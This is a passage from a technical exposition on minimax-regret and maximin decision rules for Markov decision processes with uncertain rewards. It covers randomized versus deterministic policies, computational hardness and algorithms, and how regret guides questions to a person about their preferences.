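For candidate objectives, the first order is usually the right one, because the result of the coin flip doesn't change what people want. Montiel Olea and colleagues also use this order: they calculate the expected regret in each state, then find the worst state. The second order would apply if an opponent could respond to the result, for example by moving the hidden sensor after seeing which route McMahan and colleagues' robot had taken.

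The second formula also describes the designer's situation after the coin toss. If the coin selects Plan B, the designer has a plan that could fall 12 short, and applying minimax regret again to the same options would recommend another toss. The designer therefore gains from randomizing only by committing to the result. Splitting a budget avoids this problem because it involves no random draw.

### How data change the share

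The share formula requires known bounds, but planners often have to estimate them. In Montiel Olea and colleagues' example of a policy tried in other countries, many rules minimize maximum regret when the effect at home could differ widely from the effect in the most similar country. None of these rules is simply to adopt the policy when a weighted sum of the estimates passes a threshold.

Montiel Olea and colleagues compare two of these rules, using values from an earlier empirical study. The estimate from the most similar country has a standard error of 3.9, and the effect at home could differ from the effect there by up to 18.75. The rule described earlier, which splits only when this estimate is close to zero, is almost identical to the share formula with estimated bounds. An estimate of 5 gives bounds of −13.75 and 23.75, so the policy maker applies the policy to 63 percent of the population.

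Another rule has the same maximum regret but always splits. With an estimate of 20, it treats about 92 percent of the population, while the first rule treats everyone. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that, within a natural class of rules, the first rule splits over the narrowest range of estimates. They propose it for policy makers who are reluctant to randomize, which seems sensible because it randomizes less often with the same maximum regret.

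A policy maker could avoid explicit randomization by using a trivial detail of the data in place of a coin flip. Such rules can have nearly the same expected regret as explicit randomization, but Montiel Olea and colleagues consider them unattractive. A policy maker following one might adopt a policy at an estimate of 2.1 and reject it at 2.2.

Sometimes the split doesn't depend on the data. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher 2026) describes a result by Jörg Stoye for a planner who chooses treatments by a continuous characteristic, such as exact income, and assumes nothing about how similar people with nearby incomes are. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and the status quo is known to be worth 0.7 at some income, the planner treats people with that income with probability 0.3, whatever the trial found. The share formula gives the same answer, because the effect could be anything from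 −0.7 to 0.3. The trial doesn't change the answer because a finite trial almost never includes anyone with exactly that income. If the planner assumes a limit on how much the effect can vary with income, the trial data become useful.

Splitting is even more common if large regrets count more than proportionally. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) judges rules by their average squared regret and finds that minimax-optimal rules always split, even if more data would eventually show which treatment is better. Under Opocher's formula for that case, a planner whose estimate is one standard error above zero treats about 92 percent of the population, whereas under ordinary minimax regret the planner would treat everyone.

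Squaring regret also makes dividing the population better than tossing a coin. In the example with a possible gain of 10 and loss of 6, treating 62.5 percent of people limits the squared regret to about 14. A single coin toss for the whole population can do no better than an expected squared regret of about 26, because it risks missing the full gain or incurring the full loss.

### When maximin randomizes

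Maximin recommends mixing for a similar reason, when options have their worst values under different objectives, as Plans A and B do once r3 is removed. There is no reason to mix when the same objective gives every option its worst value. In the treatment example, the worst value of treating a share *s* is −*sL*, so maximin recommends treating nobody. Manski notes that allowing the planner to split also does not change the maximin choice when two treatments both have uncertain effects and could be at their lower bounds at once.

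Maximin can also favor an even split among many options. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity* summarizes a result by Georg Pflug, Alois Pichler and David Wozabal that when investments are all highly and similarly uncertain, dividing money equally among them comes close to maximizing the lowest expected value. Suppose each of ten projects is worth 10 under nine objectives and −8 under a tenth, which is different for each project. Putting all the money into one project could lose 8, while splitting it evenly earns 8.2 under every objective.

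The summary treats this as an argument against paralysis, because doing nothing is one of the options and gets only an equal share. The argument requires the value of inaction to be as uncertain as that of every other option. If inaction is certain to be worth 0 and each project could lose 100 instead of 8, the even split is worth −1 under every objective, so maximin selects inaction.

### Objections to randomizing

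After a coin toss, the designer still ends up with one plan and that plan's regret. The toss in the three-option table selects Plan B 37 percent of the time, and if r1 is true, Plan B falls 12 short. Plan A never falls more than 7 short. Randomizing instead of choosing Plan A therefore lowers the largest expected regret from 7 to 4.42 but raises the largest possible regret from 7 to 12. Opocher makes the related point that a statistical rule's guarantee applies to the procedure for producing recommendations, not to the particular recommendation that results.

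This objection is weaker when the designer faces many similar decisions and tosses a separate coin for each, because the average regret then approaches the expected regret. For a single irreversible decision, the objection seems decisive to me unless the designer cares only about expected regret.

People may also be unwilling to defend a random choice. Opocher thinks that splitting rules have very limited practical use, because it is hard to imagine a policy maker assigning a treatment to a whole population at random. Manski reports that nobody minds when he suggests that investors diversify, but that the same suggestion for medical treatments is controversial because it seems to violate the principle of treating equals equally. He replies that everyone has the same chance of each treatment beforehand, although people end up with different ones. That answers a complaint about bias, but a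 patient who got the worse treatment could still complain. A doctor with a single patient cannot split, so Manski has the doctor choose the dose with the smallest maximum regret.

Unlike a uniform choice, random splitting has the benefit of also being an experiment. Manski proposes that a planner who treats a new group in each period should observe the results and adjust the split for the next group. With candidate objectives, this works only if someone can judge the results, because seeing what both plans produce does not by itself show which reward function is right.

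A third objection is that someone who maximizes expected utility never needs to randomize. A mixture's expected value is a weighted average of the expected values of its parts, so it cannot be higher than the best part's. If r1 and r2 are equally likely, Plan A has an expected value of 4.5, Plan B has 2 and the mixture has about 3.6. Manski notes that an expected-utility maximizer may still divide resources, as cautious investors do, if further gains count for less.

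The reply is that a designer without a prior can't tell which plan has the higher expected value. Whatever the right probabilities are, the mixture's expected value is at most 4.42 below that of any other option, while Plan A's can be 7 below. But a guarantee that ignores probabilities can allow a large expected loss. In the earlier choice between doing nothing and an action worth 1,000 or −900, minimax regret recommends acting with probability 10/19. If the favorable objective has only a 1 percent chance of being right, that policy has an expected value of about −464, compared with 0 for doing nothing.

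## How hard is each rule to compute in a Markov decision process?

In an MDP, the options are policies, usually too many to list. Planners can still solve ordinary MDPs easily because they don't need to list every policy. Whether maximin and minimax regret are also easy to compute depends mainly on how the designer describes the candidate set and on whether the policy may randomize.

### A short list of candidates

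Both rules are easy to compute if the candidate set is a short list and randomized policies are allowed. A linear program, which maximizes or minimizes a linear quantity subject to linear constraints, computes each one. Known algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time, so the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

The unknowns are the visitation frequencies *f*. They must be non-negative, and they must balance in every state:

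> total frequency of a state = probability of starting there + discount factor × frequency of the steps that lead there

For example, the cleaning robot that tosses a coin at the start has a total frequency of 5.5 in the hall, which is 1 for starting there plus 0.9 × 5 for the times it cleans the hall and stays. Every set of frequencies that balances comes from some policy, so a program can search over frequencies instead of policies. For minimax regret, the search takes three steps.

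1. Solve an ordinary MDP for each candidate *r* and record the best achievable value, *V(r)*.
2. Find the frequencies and the smallest number *δ* for which *V(r)* − *r · f* ≤ *δ* under every candidate. This is one linear program.
3. Divide each action's frequency by its state's total to get the policy.

Maximin uses no benchmarks, so its computation omits the first step and finds the largest *v* for which *r · f* ≥ *v* under every candidate.

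Staying in the hall is worth 10 under both of the robot's objectives, while going to the kitchen is worth 17 under one and −10 under the other. Under maximin, the robot stays in the hall. Under minimax regret, it should go to the kitchen with probability 7/27, which gives a regret of about 5.2 under each objective. This corresponds to moving to the kitchen with a probability of about 3.4 percent at each step in the hall.

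### Maximin with linear constraints

When linear constraints define the candidate set, it usually contains infinitely many reward functions. Maximin is still a linear program. Suppose the designer knows that moving has a reward of −1, that cleaning the hall is worth at least 0.5 and cleaning the kitchen at least −1, and that these last two rewards add up to at least 1. If *h* and *k* are the rewards for cleaning the hall and the kitchen, the coin-tossing robot's value is

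> 5*h* + 4.5*k* − 0.5 = 4.5(*h* + *k*) + 0.5*h* − 0.5 ≥ 4.5 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 4.25

This multiplies one constraint by 4.5 and another by 0.5 and adds them up. Any such combination proves that the policy is worth at least some amount. The duality theorem of linear programming says that the best combination gives exactly the worst-case value, here 4.25. If the constraints are *Cr* ≥ *d* and *y* is the list of multipliers, maximin therefore becomes

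> max over *f* and *y* of *d · y*, where *y* ≥ 0, *yC* = *f*, and *f* balances

The adversary's minimization is now a maximization, so a single program can choose the policy and the multipliers together. If the only constraints are separate bounds on each reward, the program reduces to an ordinary MDP with every reward set to its lower bound.

Regan and Boutilier computed maximin with a variation of an algorithm by McMahan and colleagues, which needs only a pair of linear programs. This took significantly less time than computing minimax regret. The multiplicative-weights algorithm from apprenticeship learning can also approximate the maximin solution.

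### Why max regret is harder

The same step fails for minimax regret because the adversary's problem is already a maximum, and of the wrong kind:

> max regret of *f* = max over *r* of [ *V(r)* − *r · f* ]

*V(r)* is the maximum of a set of linear functions, one for each policy, so it is convex. Suppose the kitchen's reward is unknown but lies between −1 and 2. The coin-tossing robot's regret is 10 when the reward is −1, falls to 0 at 11/9, and rises to 3.5 at 2. A convex function can have several peaks, but on a bounded set with flat sides its maximum always occurs at a corner.

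One interval has two corners, so the linear program with two candidates gives the minimax-regret policy for the whole interval. But *n* independent intervals have 2<sup>*n*</sup> corners. Fifty unknown rewards give about 10<sup>15</sup> corners, and the 900 in Regan and Boutilier's server problem give almost 10<sup>271</sup>.

In 2009 Huan Xu and Shie Mannor proved that computing a minimax-regret policy is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for it would also solve many famous problems that have no known polynomial-time method. Their result concerns candidate sets defined by linear constraints, and it holds even when the policy may randomize. It does not apply to short lists of candidates, or to sets with few corners, however many candidates they contain. For example, the apprenticeship game's candidate set contains every weighted average of *k* features but has only *k* corners, so computing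 minimax regret over it requires solving *k* ordinary MDPs and one linear program.

### Adding the worst candidate and trying again

In 2009, Regan and Boutilier introduced a method that avoids listing all the corners, on the assumption that only a few affect the final choice.

1. Keep a short list of reward functions, each with its best achievable value, and solve the linear program for this list. An adversary limited to the list can do no more damage than an unrestricted one, so the resulting *δ* is at most the true minimax regret.
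2. Find the true max regret of the resulting policy over the whole candidate set, along with the reward function that causes it. This number is at least the minimax regret.
3. If the two numbers agree, the policy is optimal. Otherwise, add the new reward function to the list and return to the first step.

When only the kitchen's reward is unknown, two rounds are enough.

| Kitchen rewards on the list | Policy | *δ* for the list | True max regret |
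|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Go to the kitchen | 0 | 20 |
| 2 and −1 | Go with probability 7/27 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

Finding the true max regret is the hard step because the calculation multiplies two unknowns, the reward function and the rival policy's frequencies. Regan and Boutilier avoid the product by working with the rival's value in each state. For each state and action, they add a variable that is 1 if the rival takes that action in that state and 0 otherwise. A constraint limits the state's value to what the action earns when the variable is 1, and a large constant makes the constraint irrelevant when the variable is 0. The result is a mixed-integer program, a linear program with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Software solves such programs by a search that can take exponentially long.

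On random MDPs with five actions, computation time grew faster than linearly with the number of states, and exact computation was feasible only for small MDPs. However, the method needed relatively few rounds, and the gap between its lower and upper bounds on minimax regret shrank quickly at the start. These bounds still hold if a designer stops early.

Regan and Boutilier also let the whole-number variables take fractional values, which turns the hard step into a linear program. The linear program finds one of the candidate reward functions, and solving an ordinary MDP for that function gives the policy's regret under it. The policy's regret might be higher under another candidate, so the method can stop too soon. Over 100 runs, the average error in minimax regret was well under 10 percent, and the error in max regret did not increase with the number of states. On the server problem, each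 calculation took less than 3 seconds.

The approximate figure can be too low but never too high, so a designer can't offer it as a guarantee. That matters less if the calculation only helps choose the next question to ask a person, which was its main purpose. A designer who needs a guarantee can run the exact search once, on the final policy.

### Listing the rivals instead

If the rival policy is known, finding the worst reward function is easy. When each reward varies independently within an interval, the adversary sets it to its upper bound where the rival takes the action more often than the chosen policy does, and to its lower bound elsewhere. The problem is hard because there are so many possible rivals.

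*Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) uses the fact that the worst rival is always a nondominated policy, meaning one that is optimal under some candidate objective. Once all the nondominated policies are listed, one small linear program for each can replace the mixed-integer search. On MDPs with 3 to 7 states, this took roughly a tenth of the time. Xu and Mannor had proposed putting the whole list into a single linear program, but that took over 100 seconds when there were more than 1,000 nondominated policies.

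Regan and Boutilier's algorithm, πWitness, starts the list with the optimal policy for an arbitrary candidate. It then considers small changes to each policy on the list, such as taking a different action once in one state and following the policy afterwards. For each change, it uses a linear program to search for a candidate under which the changed policy beats every policy on the list. If one exists, the algorithm solves the MDP for that candidate and adds the optimal policy. Regan and Boutilier prove that the list is complete when no such candidate exists for any small change to any policy on it.

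The running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP and the number of nondominated policies, but this number can itself be exponential. It depends mostly on how many separate unknowns make up the reward function. With 64 states, the averages over 20 random MDPs were:

| Unknowns in the reward function | Nondominated policies | Time to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
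| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

In contrast, with two unknowns, increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 raised the average number of policies only from about 3 to 11. A designer can therefore make the problem much easier by describing the reward with a few features rather than a separate number for each state and action.

A partial list may also be enough. If it understates the best achievable value by at most *ε* under every candidate, the calculated minimax regret is at most *ε* too low. Regan and Boutilier prove that the chosen policy's maximum regret is at most 2*ε* above the minimum. The bound falls to *ε* if the choice of policy is unrestricted, because the policy's true maximum regret is at most *ε* above the calculated figure, which is no higher than the minimum. In MDPs with 256 states and six unknowns, 500 policies brought the relative error below 2 percent.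 Finding them took under two hours, but the designer only has to do this once. Each calculation of minimax regret then took less than 0.4 seconds.

πWitness slows down as its list grows because it compares each change with every policy found so far. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, avoid these comparisons. Each nondominated policy is optimal in its own region of the candidate set, and the regions fit together like countries on a map. A policy stays optimal as long as no single change of action would improve it, which gives a linear inequality for each state and action. These inequalities are the region's borders. The algorithm steps across each border, finds the optimal policy on the other side, and continues until it has visited every region. The time for each policy doesn't depend on how many others there are, so the total grows only in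 proportion to their number.

Oh and Kim report speedups of orders of magnitude. They also have a faster approximate version, which follows random straight lines through the candidate set and collects the policies whose regions the lines cross. In MDPs with 64 states and about 10,700 nondominated policies, it came within 10 percent of the true minimax regret in 19 seconds, compared with 147 seconds for πWitness stopped early. But it needed about 575 policies, while πWitness needed only 56 because it explores the most promising policies first. A longer list slows each later calculation, so the approximate version loses part of its speed advantage if the designer recalculates minimax regret after every answer from a person. Neither algorithm removes the underlying difficulty, which is that there can be as many nondominated policies as deterministic ones.

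### Sampling candidates

Another approach is to draw a limited number of candidates at random and plan for those. If only the rewards are uncertain, the linear program from the start of this section solves the resulting problem. This approach is harder when the designer is also unsure how the world responds to actions, because the same policy then has different visitation frequencies in each sampled MDP, and no single list of frequencies describes it.

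In *Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2013), Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues handled this case with a mixed-integer program. The program uses straight-line segments to approximate the products of the policy's action probabilities and the values that follow. To get more from a small sample, they draw many MDPs and keep those whose optimal policies differ most. They tested this on a rescue problem on a 4-by-4 grid with randomly placed obstacles and rewards. With 15 sampled MDPs, the policy's regret on the sample was within 10 percent of its regret on a test set of 250.

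That is encouraging for a grid of 16 cells, but the test set came from the same distribution as the sample. Minimax regret often depends on one extreme candidate, like the objective that made Plan B worth 1,000 in an earlier example. A small random sample will probably miss such a candidate, which makes the calculated regret too low. Sampling also requires a probability distribution. The rule doesn't use the probabilities directly, but they determine which candidates it is applied to.

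### Regret one step at a time

Ordinary MDP planning is fast because it works backwards from the last step to the first. This also works for maximin if the adversary can choose the reward separately at each step. Regan and Boutilier thought that allowing this under minimax regret would give the adversary too much power, since only one reward function is true and it applies at every step.

Ahmed and colleagues therefore replace regret with a simpler quantity. At each step, they take the highest reward available in the current state and subtract the reward the policy earns there. They can minimize the total of these shortfalls by working backwards from the last step if the uncertainty at each step is independent of the others. On their largest problems, this method took less than a minute, while the other methods took up to 15 minutes.

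However, a policy with a small total can still have a large regret. *Sampling Based Approaches for Minimizing Regret in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes (MDPs)* (Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three cells in a row. An agent starts in the first cell, and only the third has a reward, which is either 1 or 2. If the agent stays in the first cell, it always gets the best reward available there, so its total is 0. Minimizing the substitute therefore keeps the agent in the first cell, whereas minimizing the maximum regret moves it to the third.

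The 2017 paper also introduces a method that starts with a random policy and improves it one time step at a time, until no change at a single step lowers the max regret. The result may be only a local optimum, since changing two steps at once could still help. On rescue and inventory problems, the method still produced lower max regrets than the mixed-integer program, which tries to minimize regret directly. No policy can have a lower max regret than the exact minimum over the same sample, so the mixed-integer program's worse results come from its approximations, not from the goal of minimizing regret.

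In 2021 Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes found a way to calculate regret step by step without ignoring the future. They used a Bellman equation, which relates a quantity in one state to the same quantity in the next. With rewards and a discount factor of 0.9, it is

> regret from *s* = [ *V\*(s)* − *Q\*(s, a)* ] + 0.9 × expected regret from the next state

Here *V\*(s)* is the best achievable value from state *s*, and *Q\*(s, a)* is the value of taking action *a* once and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose cleaning the kitchen has a reward of 2, but the cleaning robot stays in the hall. In the hall, *V\** is 17, while cleaning the hall once and then acting optimally is worth 1 + 0.9 × 17 = 16.3, so the robot loses 0.7 at each step. The discounted sum of these losses is 7, which is the policy's regret. In the three-cell example, standing still now counts as a mistake because it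 delays the reward.

The equation is exact for a single candidate, but Regan and Boutilier's concern applies again when the adversary picks the worst candidate at every step. For the robot that goes to the kitchen with probability 7/27, an adversary could set the kitchen's reward to 2 while the robot is in the hall and to −1 once it is in the kitchen. The robot's regret would then be about 9.4, although no single reward function gives it a regret above 5.2. For uncertainty that persists from step to step, Rigter and his colleagues developed approximations that consider several steps at a time.

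### When the policy must be deterministic

The easy cases above allow randomized policies. The problem is much harder if the designer wants a deterministic policy, perhaps because people must be able to check or explain it.

*Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke, 2024) studies maximin when the designer has an estimate of each reward and a limit on how many can fall below their estimates. It proves that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even if the agent acts only twice and only one final reward can fall below its estimate. The candidate set is then short, with one candidate for each reward that could fall and one in which none does. An earlier result by Mannor and others shows that the best policy can be found in polynomial time if it may randomize.

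Finding the best fixed plan can be hard, as a small example shows. Suppose parcels arrive at three offices with probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 percent, and each office sends its parcels to one of two warehouses. A delivered parcel is worth 1, but one of the warehouses may turn out to be useless. The best fixed plan sends the first office's parcels to one warehouse and the rest to the other, which guarantees an expected value of 0.4 per parcel. If each office instead tosses a coin for every parcel, the guarantee rises to 0.5. The best fixed plan must divide the parcels as evenly as possible, and finding that division is NP-hard when there are many offices and warehouses.

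A designer might settle for an approximate answer. Wu and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for the two-step case that guarantees almost a fifth of the best worst-case value. They also prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best value for longer problems with more uncertain rewards.

The hardness result also applies to minimax regret, although Wu and colleagues do not discuss that rule. In their proof's construction, someone who knew which warehouse was useless could always avoid it and earn 1. The best achievable value is therefore the same under every candidate objective, so minimax regret and maximin utility pick the same policy.

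### Preparing more than one policy

Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, relax the problem in a different way. They consider a designer who will learn which MDP is the true one shortly before the policy has to run. The designer could then use an optimal policy, but a rescue team, for example, can train for only a few plans. So the designer prepares *k* deterministic policies and later uses the best of them:

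> min over sets of *k* policies of [ max over candidates of ( smallest regret of any policy in the set ) ]

In the three-option table, a designer who can prepare only one plan chooses Plan A, which has a maximum regret of 7. Preparing both Plan A and Plan B lowers the maximum regret to 1, because each is best under one objective and both fall 1 short of the best option under r3.

Lutz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even when *k* is 1. Their proof uses candidates that differ in how the world responds to actions. Their exact algorithm, KAPS, searches over ways to group the candidates and over policies for each group to share. It discards a branch of the search if, even with each candidate using its own best policy from that branch, at least one would have higher regret than the best solution so far.

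The first experiment compared KAPS with older methods at *k* = 1 on 13 test problems, with a limit of five minutes each. Four of the problems show how much the results vary.

| Max regret found | Ahmed and colleagues, step-by-step shortfalls | Rigter and colleagues | Ahmed and colleagues, mixed-integer program | KAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, 18 states | 31.5 | 5.92 | 5.92 | 5.92 |
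| Disaster rescue, 32 states | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Disaster rescue, 100 states | 3.56 | 1.18 | 9.28 | 1.06 |
| Taxi, 501 states | 21.3 | 38.9 | 21.3 | 12.5 |

KAPS found the lowest regret on 11 of the 13 problems, and its regret was 0.01 higher than the mixed-integer program's on the other two. It proved its answer optimal on nine problems, compared with three for the mixed-integer program. The other methods cannot prove optimality. They also don't always beat the simple approach of taking the optimal policy for each candidate objective and keeping the one with the smallest maximum regret. That approach gave 0.49 on the smaller rescue problem in less than a second.

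One group of test problems shows that banning randomized policies can make minimax regret much harder to compute. A machine wears out, and the designer is unsure what repairs and replacements cost, so the 18 candidates differ only in their rewards. With 51 states, the mixed-integer program reached its five-minute limit with a regret 92 percent lower than the one it had found still not ruled out. KAPS solved the problem in under a second. If the policy could randomize, solving 18 ordinary MDPs and one linear program would be enough.

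Adding a second policy to the set always brought the biggest improvement. The second policy removed all regret in the power-management problem and in Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses slippery ice with holes in unknown places, and substantially reduced regret in the other problems. For *k* = 2, KAPS solved machine-maintenance problems with up to 501 states, or with up to 100 candidates, in about 100 seconds or less.

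These gains depend on learning the truth before the policy runs. A rescue team can inspect the site to see which roads are blocked, but no such inspection reveals the right reward function. Preparing several policies for different candidate objectives therefore makes sense when someone can identify the right objective later. A manufacturer might do this for a cleaning robot if each buyer can say whether a child sleeps next to the kitchen.

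## How does regret choose the next question, and when can questioning stop?

Asking a person for the exact value of every reward in a large MDP would take far too long, and many of the answers would not change the policy. Minimax regret measures how much value could be lost because of the remaining uncertainty, so a designer can use it to pick questions and to decide when to stop.

*Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) describes the procedure for choices such as renting a car. Regan and Boutilier apply it to MDPs.

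1. Compute the minimax-regret policy for the current candidate set.
2. Find the reward function and rival policy that give this policy its max regret.
3. If the max regret is low enough, stop and use the policy.
4. Otherwise, ask about a reward that affects the comparison between the policy and its rival.
5. Remove the candidates that the answer rules out, and return to the first step.

Removing candidates can't raise any policy's max regret, so minimax regret never goes up from one round to the next.

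### Choosing a question for the robot's owner

The simplest question is a bound query, "Is *r(s, a)* at least *b*?", where *r(s, a)* is the reward for action *a* in state *s*. A yes raises the lower bound on that reward to *b*, and a no lowers the upper bound to *b*. The designer has to choose which reward to ask about and where to set *b*.

Suppose the cleaning robot's owner has said that the reward is 1 for cleaning the hall, −1 for moving, and between −1 and 2 for cleaning the kitchen. The robot can now also polish the hall floor, with a reward between −6 and 0. Polishing is always worse than cleaning the hall, so the minimax-regret policy is the same as before. The robot goes to the kitchen with probability 7/27, and its max regret is about 5.2.

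Regan and Boutilier compare two ways of choosing the question. Both use the gap of a reward, which is its upper bound minus its lower bound, and set *b* at the midpoint of the range.

> Halve largest gap: ask about the (*s, a*) with the largest gap(*s, a*)
>
> Current solution: ask about the (*s, a*) with the largest max[ *f(s, a)*, *g(s, a)* ] × gap(*s, a*)

Here *f* and *g* are the visitation frequencies of the minimax-regret policy and its rival. An action that neither policy ever takes has a weighted gap of zero, because its reward has no effect on the difference between them. In the robot's case, one of the worst candidates sets the kitchen's reward to 2, and the rival then goes straight to the kitchen.

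| Unknown reward | Range | Gap | *f* | *g* | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the kitchen | −1 to 2 | 3 | 2.3 | 9 | 27 |
| Polishing the hall | −6 to 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the halve-largest-gap rule, the designer asks about polishing first, and the minimax regret stays at 5.2 whatever the owner answers. Under the current-solution rule, the designer asks whether cleaning the kitchen is worth at least 0.5.

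| Answers so far | Kitchen reward | Policy | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 to 2 | Go with probability 7/27 | 5.2 |
| Not at least 0.5 | −1 to 0.5 | Stay in the hall | 0 |
| At least 0.5 | 0.5 to 2 | Go with probability 14/27 | 3.4 |
| At least 0.5, not at least 1.25 | 0.5 to 1.25 | Go with probability 1/27 | 0.24 |
| At least 1.25 | 1.25 to 2 | Go to the kitchen | 0 |

If the first answer is no, the designer can stop without learning whether cleaning the kitchen is good or bad, because going to the kitchen is then worth at most 3.5 and staying in the hall is worth 10.

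Setting *b* at 11/9 would have been better than setting it at the midpoint, because going to the kitchen and staying in the hall are equally good when the kitchen's reward is 11/9. Asking whether the reward is at least 11/9 would have settled the choice in one question, whatever the answer. With many unknown rewards, there is usually no such obvious break-even point. The designer would have to compare many possible questions by working out the minimax regret after each possible answer.

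In *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, Wang and Boutilier (2003) showed how to find the best next question in polynomial time when the designer looks only one question ahead. They did this for several measures of improvement, one of which did considerably better than the others in their experiments and came with a guarantee of improvement.

### Guaranteed progress and useful questions

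The halve-largest-gap rule has the better guarantee, although it looks poor in the robot example. Boutilier and colleagues study options described by features, such as a house's number of bedrooms and yard size. An option's value is a sum of parts, each depending on a few features. They prove that minimax regret is at most *ε* after *n* log<sub>2</sub>(*m*/*ε*) questions, where there are *n* unknown numbers and *m* is the sum of the largest gaps in each part.

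Their house-buying problem has 160 unknown numbers, so reducing the bound to a hundredth of its starting value takes about 1,060 questions. A similar bound holds in an MDP. With a discount factor of 0.9, minimax regret is at most 10 times the largest gap, because the policy that is optimal for the midpoints of all the ranges never has more regret than that. Halving the largest gap in a problem with 900 unknown rewards can take 900 questions.

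Boutilier and colleagues found that the current-solution rule works much better in practice. It is still effective if the designer stops the minimax-regret calculation early to give the person a quick response. They also tested a rule that needs less computation, based on the option with the highest possible value and the option with the highest guaranteed value, which are both easy to find. This rule worked almost as well, but without the same strong guarantees.

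### The 2009 experiments

Regan and Boutilier tested the approach on 20 random MDPs with 50 unknown rewards each. With current-solution questions, minimax regret fell to zero in under 100 questions on average, which proves that the final policy is optimal. At that point, 67.8 percent of the initial uncertainty about the rewards remained. Using 100 questions to halve each reward's range twice would have left only 25 percent. The current-solution questions left more uncertainty, but it no longer affected the choice of policy.

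Regan and Boutilier also used maximin to choose questions. Except at the start, the questions chosen by minimax regret led to policies with a higher worst-case value. Maximin led early because it gives the best worst case for any one candidate set. Later, the two methods' questions had produced different candidate sets, and a designer can guarantee a higher value with the set that better questions produce.

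For example, the cleaning robot stays in the hall under maximin, so its frequency for cleaning the kitchen is zero. If the designer weights the gaps by the maximin policy's frequencies, every weighted gap is zero and the designer has nothing left to ask. The robot then stays in the hall even if the kitchen policy is worth 17. Minimax regret includes what a rival policy could gain in the kitchen, so the designer asks about the kitchen. If the owner answers yes twice, the robot can guarantee 10.25 by going to the kitchen, compared with 10 in the hall.

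Maximin can also prompt unnecessary questions. Suppose the owner has said that the kitchen's reward is below 0.5, but the hall's reward could be anything from 0.9 to 1.1. Staying in the hall is best and the minimax regret is zero, so questioning can stop. Maximin doesn't show this, because it never considers how well other policies could do. A designer who chooses questions by how often the maximin policy visits each room would keep asking about the hall.

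The difference was larger in the server problem. With minimax regret, the questions concerned about 12 percent of the problem's 900 rewards, compared with 68 percent under maximin. Regan and Boutilier used their faster, approximate calculation here, so the result shows that the questions were well focused, but not that the final policy was nearly optimal.

### Fewer unknowns

Describing the reward function with fewer numbers reduces both the number of questions needed and the computing time. Suppose a state consists of seven yes-or-no facts, which gives 128 states. If the reward is the sum of three parts that each depend on one fact, six numbers describe it. Regan and Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, developed ways of choosing questions for reward functions like this and tested them on computer systems that manage themselves and on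 assistive technology.

Regan and Boutilier give an example of the second kind in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*. A system guides a person with dementia through a task such as washing their hands. It can do nothing, give one of several increasingly intrusive prompts, or call a caregiver. A reward function could have about 3,000 entries, one for each action in each state. But the designer can build it from a reward for finishing, a smaller reward for each step completed, and penalties for delays and prompts, which leaves 12 unknown numbers.

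The experiment used simulated answers to bound queries. About 60 questions, or five per unknown, were enough to find the optimal policy. About 12 questions brought the upper limit on max regret down to 20 percent of its starting value. To respond quickly, the program compared its policy with a short list of rivals, which it revised while waiting for each answer. With a fixed list, reaching 20 percent took almost 35 questions, and the limit stopped falling at about 18 percent after 40. The questions were good enough in both cases, but the fixed list was too short to prove that the remaining regret was small.

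### Questions people can answer

The owner may find it hard to say whether cleaning the kitchen is worth at least 0.5. A standard gamble turns this question into a choice. Suppose the best outcome has a reward of 2 and the worst has a reward of −6. A gamble that gives the best outcome with a probability of about 81 percent, and otherwise the worst, is worth 0.5 on average. The designer can ask whether the owner prefers a clean kitchen to this gamble. If the owner can't decide, Boutilier and colleagues suggest recording that the two are worth about the same.

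Comparisons don't need gambles, since the designer can show the person two options and ask which is better. The answer gives a linear constraint, because it means one sum of unknown numbers is at least as large as another. But it may not bound any single number, which makes max regret harder to compute. Weng and Zanuttini, in *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, use comparisons when only the order of the rewards is known. Their algorithm asks a tutor to compare sequences of rewards while it searches for the best policy.

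People can also comment on what the agent plans to do. Benavent and Zanuttini (2018), in *An Experimental Study of Advice in Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, let a person review the minimax-regret policy and point out a state where another action would be better than the planned one, even if the person doesn't know which action is best. This rules out every reward function under which the suggested action is worse than the planned one. The agent then computes a new policy, and the person can comment again.

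Benavent and Zanuttini add advice that includes a reason. In their example, a navigation device chooses road X because it is shorter, but the driver wants to take road Y to see a canyon. If the driver says only "take Y," the device may switch back to X at the first opportunity. If the driver also mentions the canyon, the device can infer something about how much the view is worth and stay on Y until the canyon. Their experiments on random MDPs suggest that it is worthwhile for the person and the agent to keep interacting.

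### When to stop

The usual rule is to stop when minimax regret falls below a tolerance *τ* that the designer sets in advance. If *τ* is 0.5, the designer in the robot example can stop after a yes and a no, when the minimax regret is 0.24. Randomizing at that point helps little, because staying in the hall has a max regret of only 0.25.

If the calculation is approximate, the designer has to allow for the error. Regan and Boutilier require that

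> calculated minimax regret + largest possible error from the partial list of rivals ≤ *τ*

This is why revising the list of rivals made it possible to stop sooner in the dementia example.

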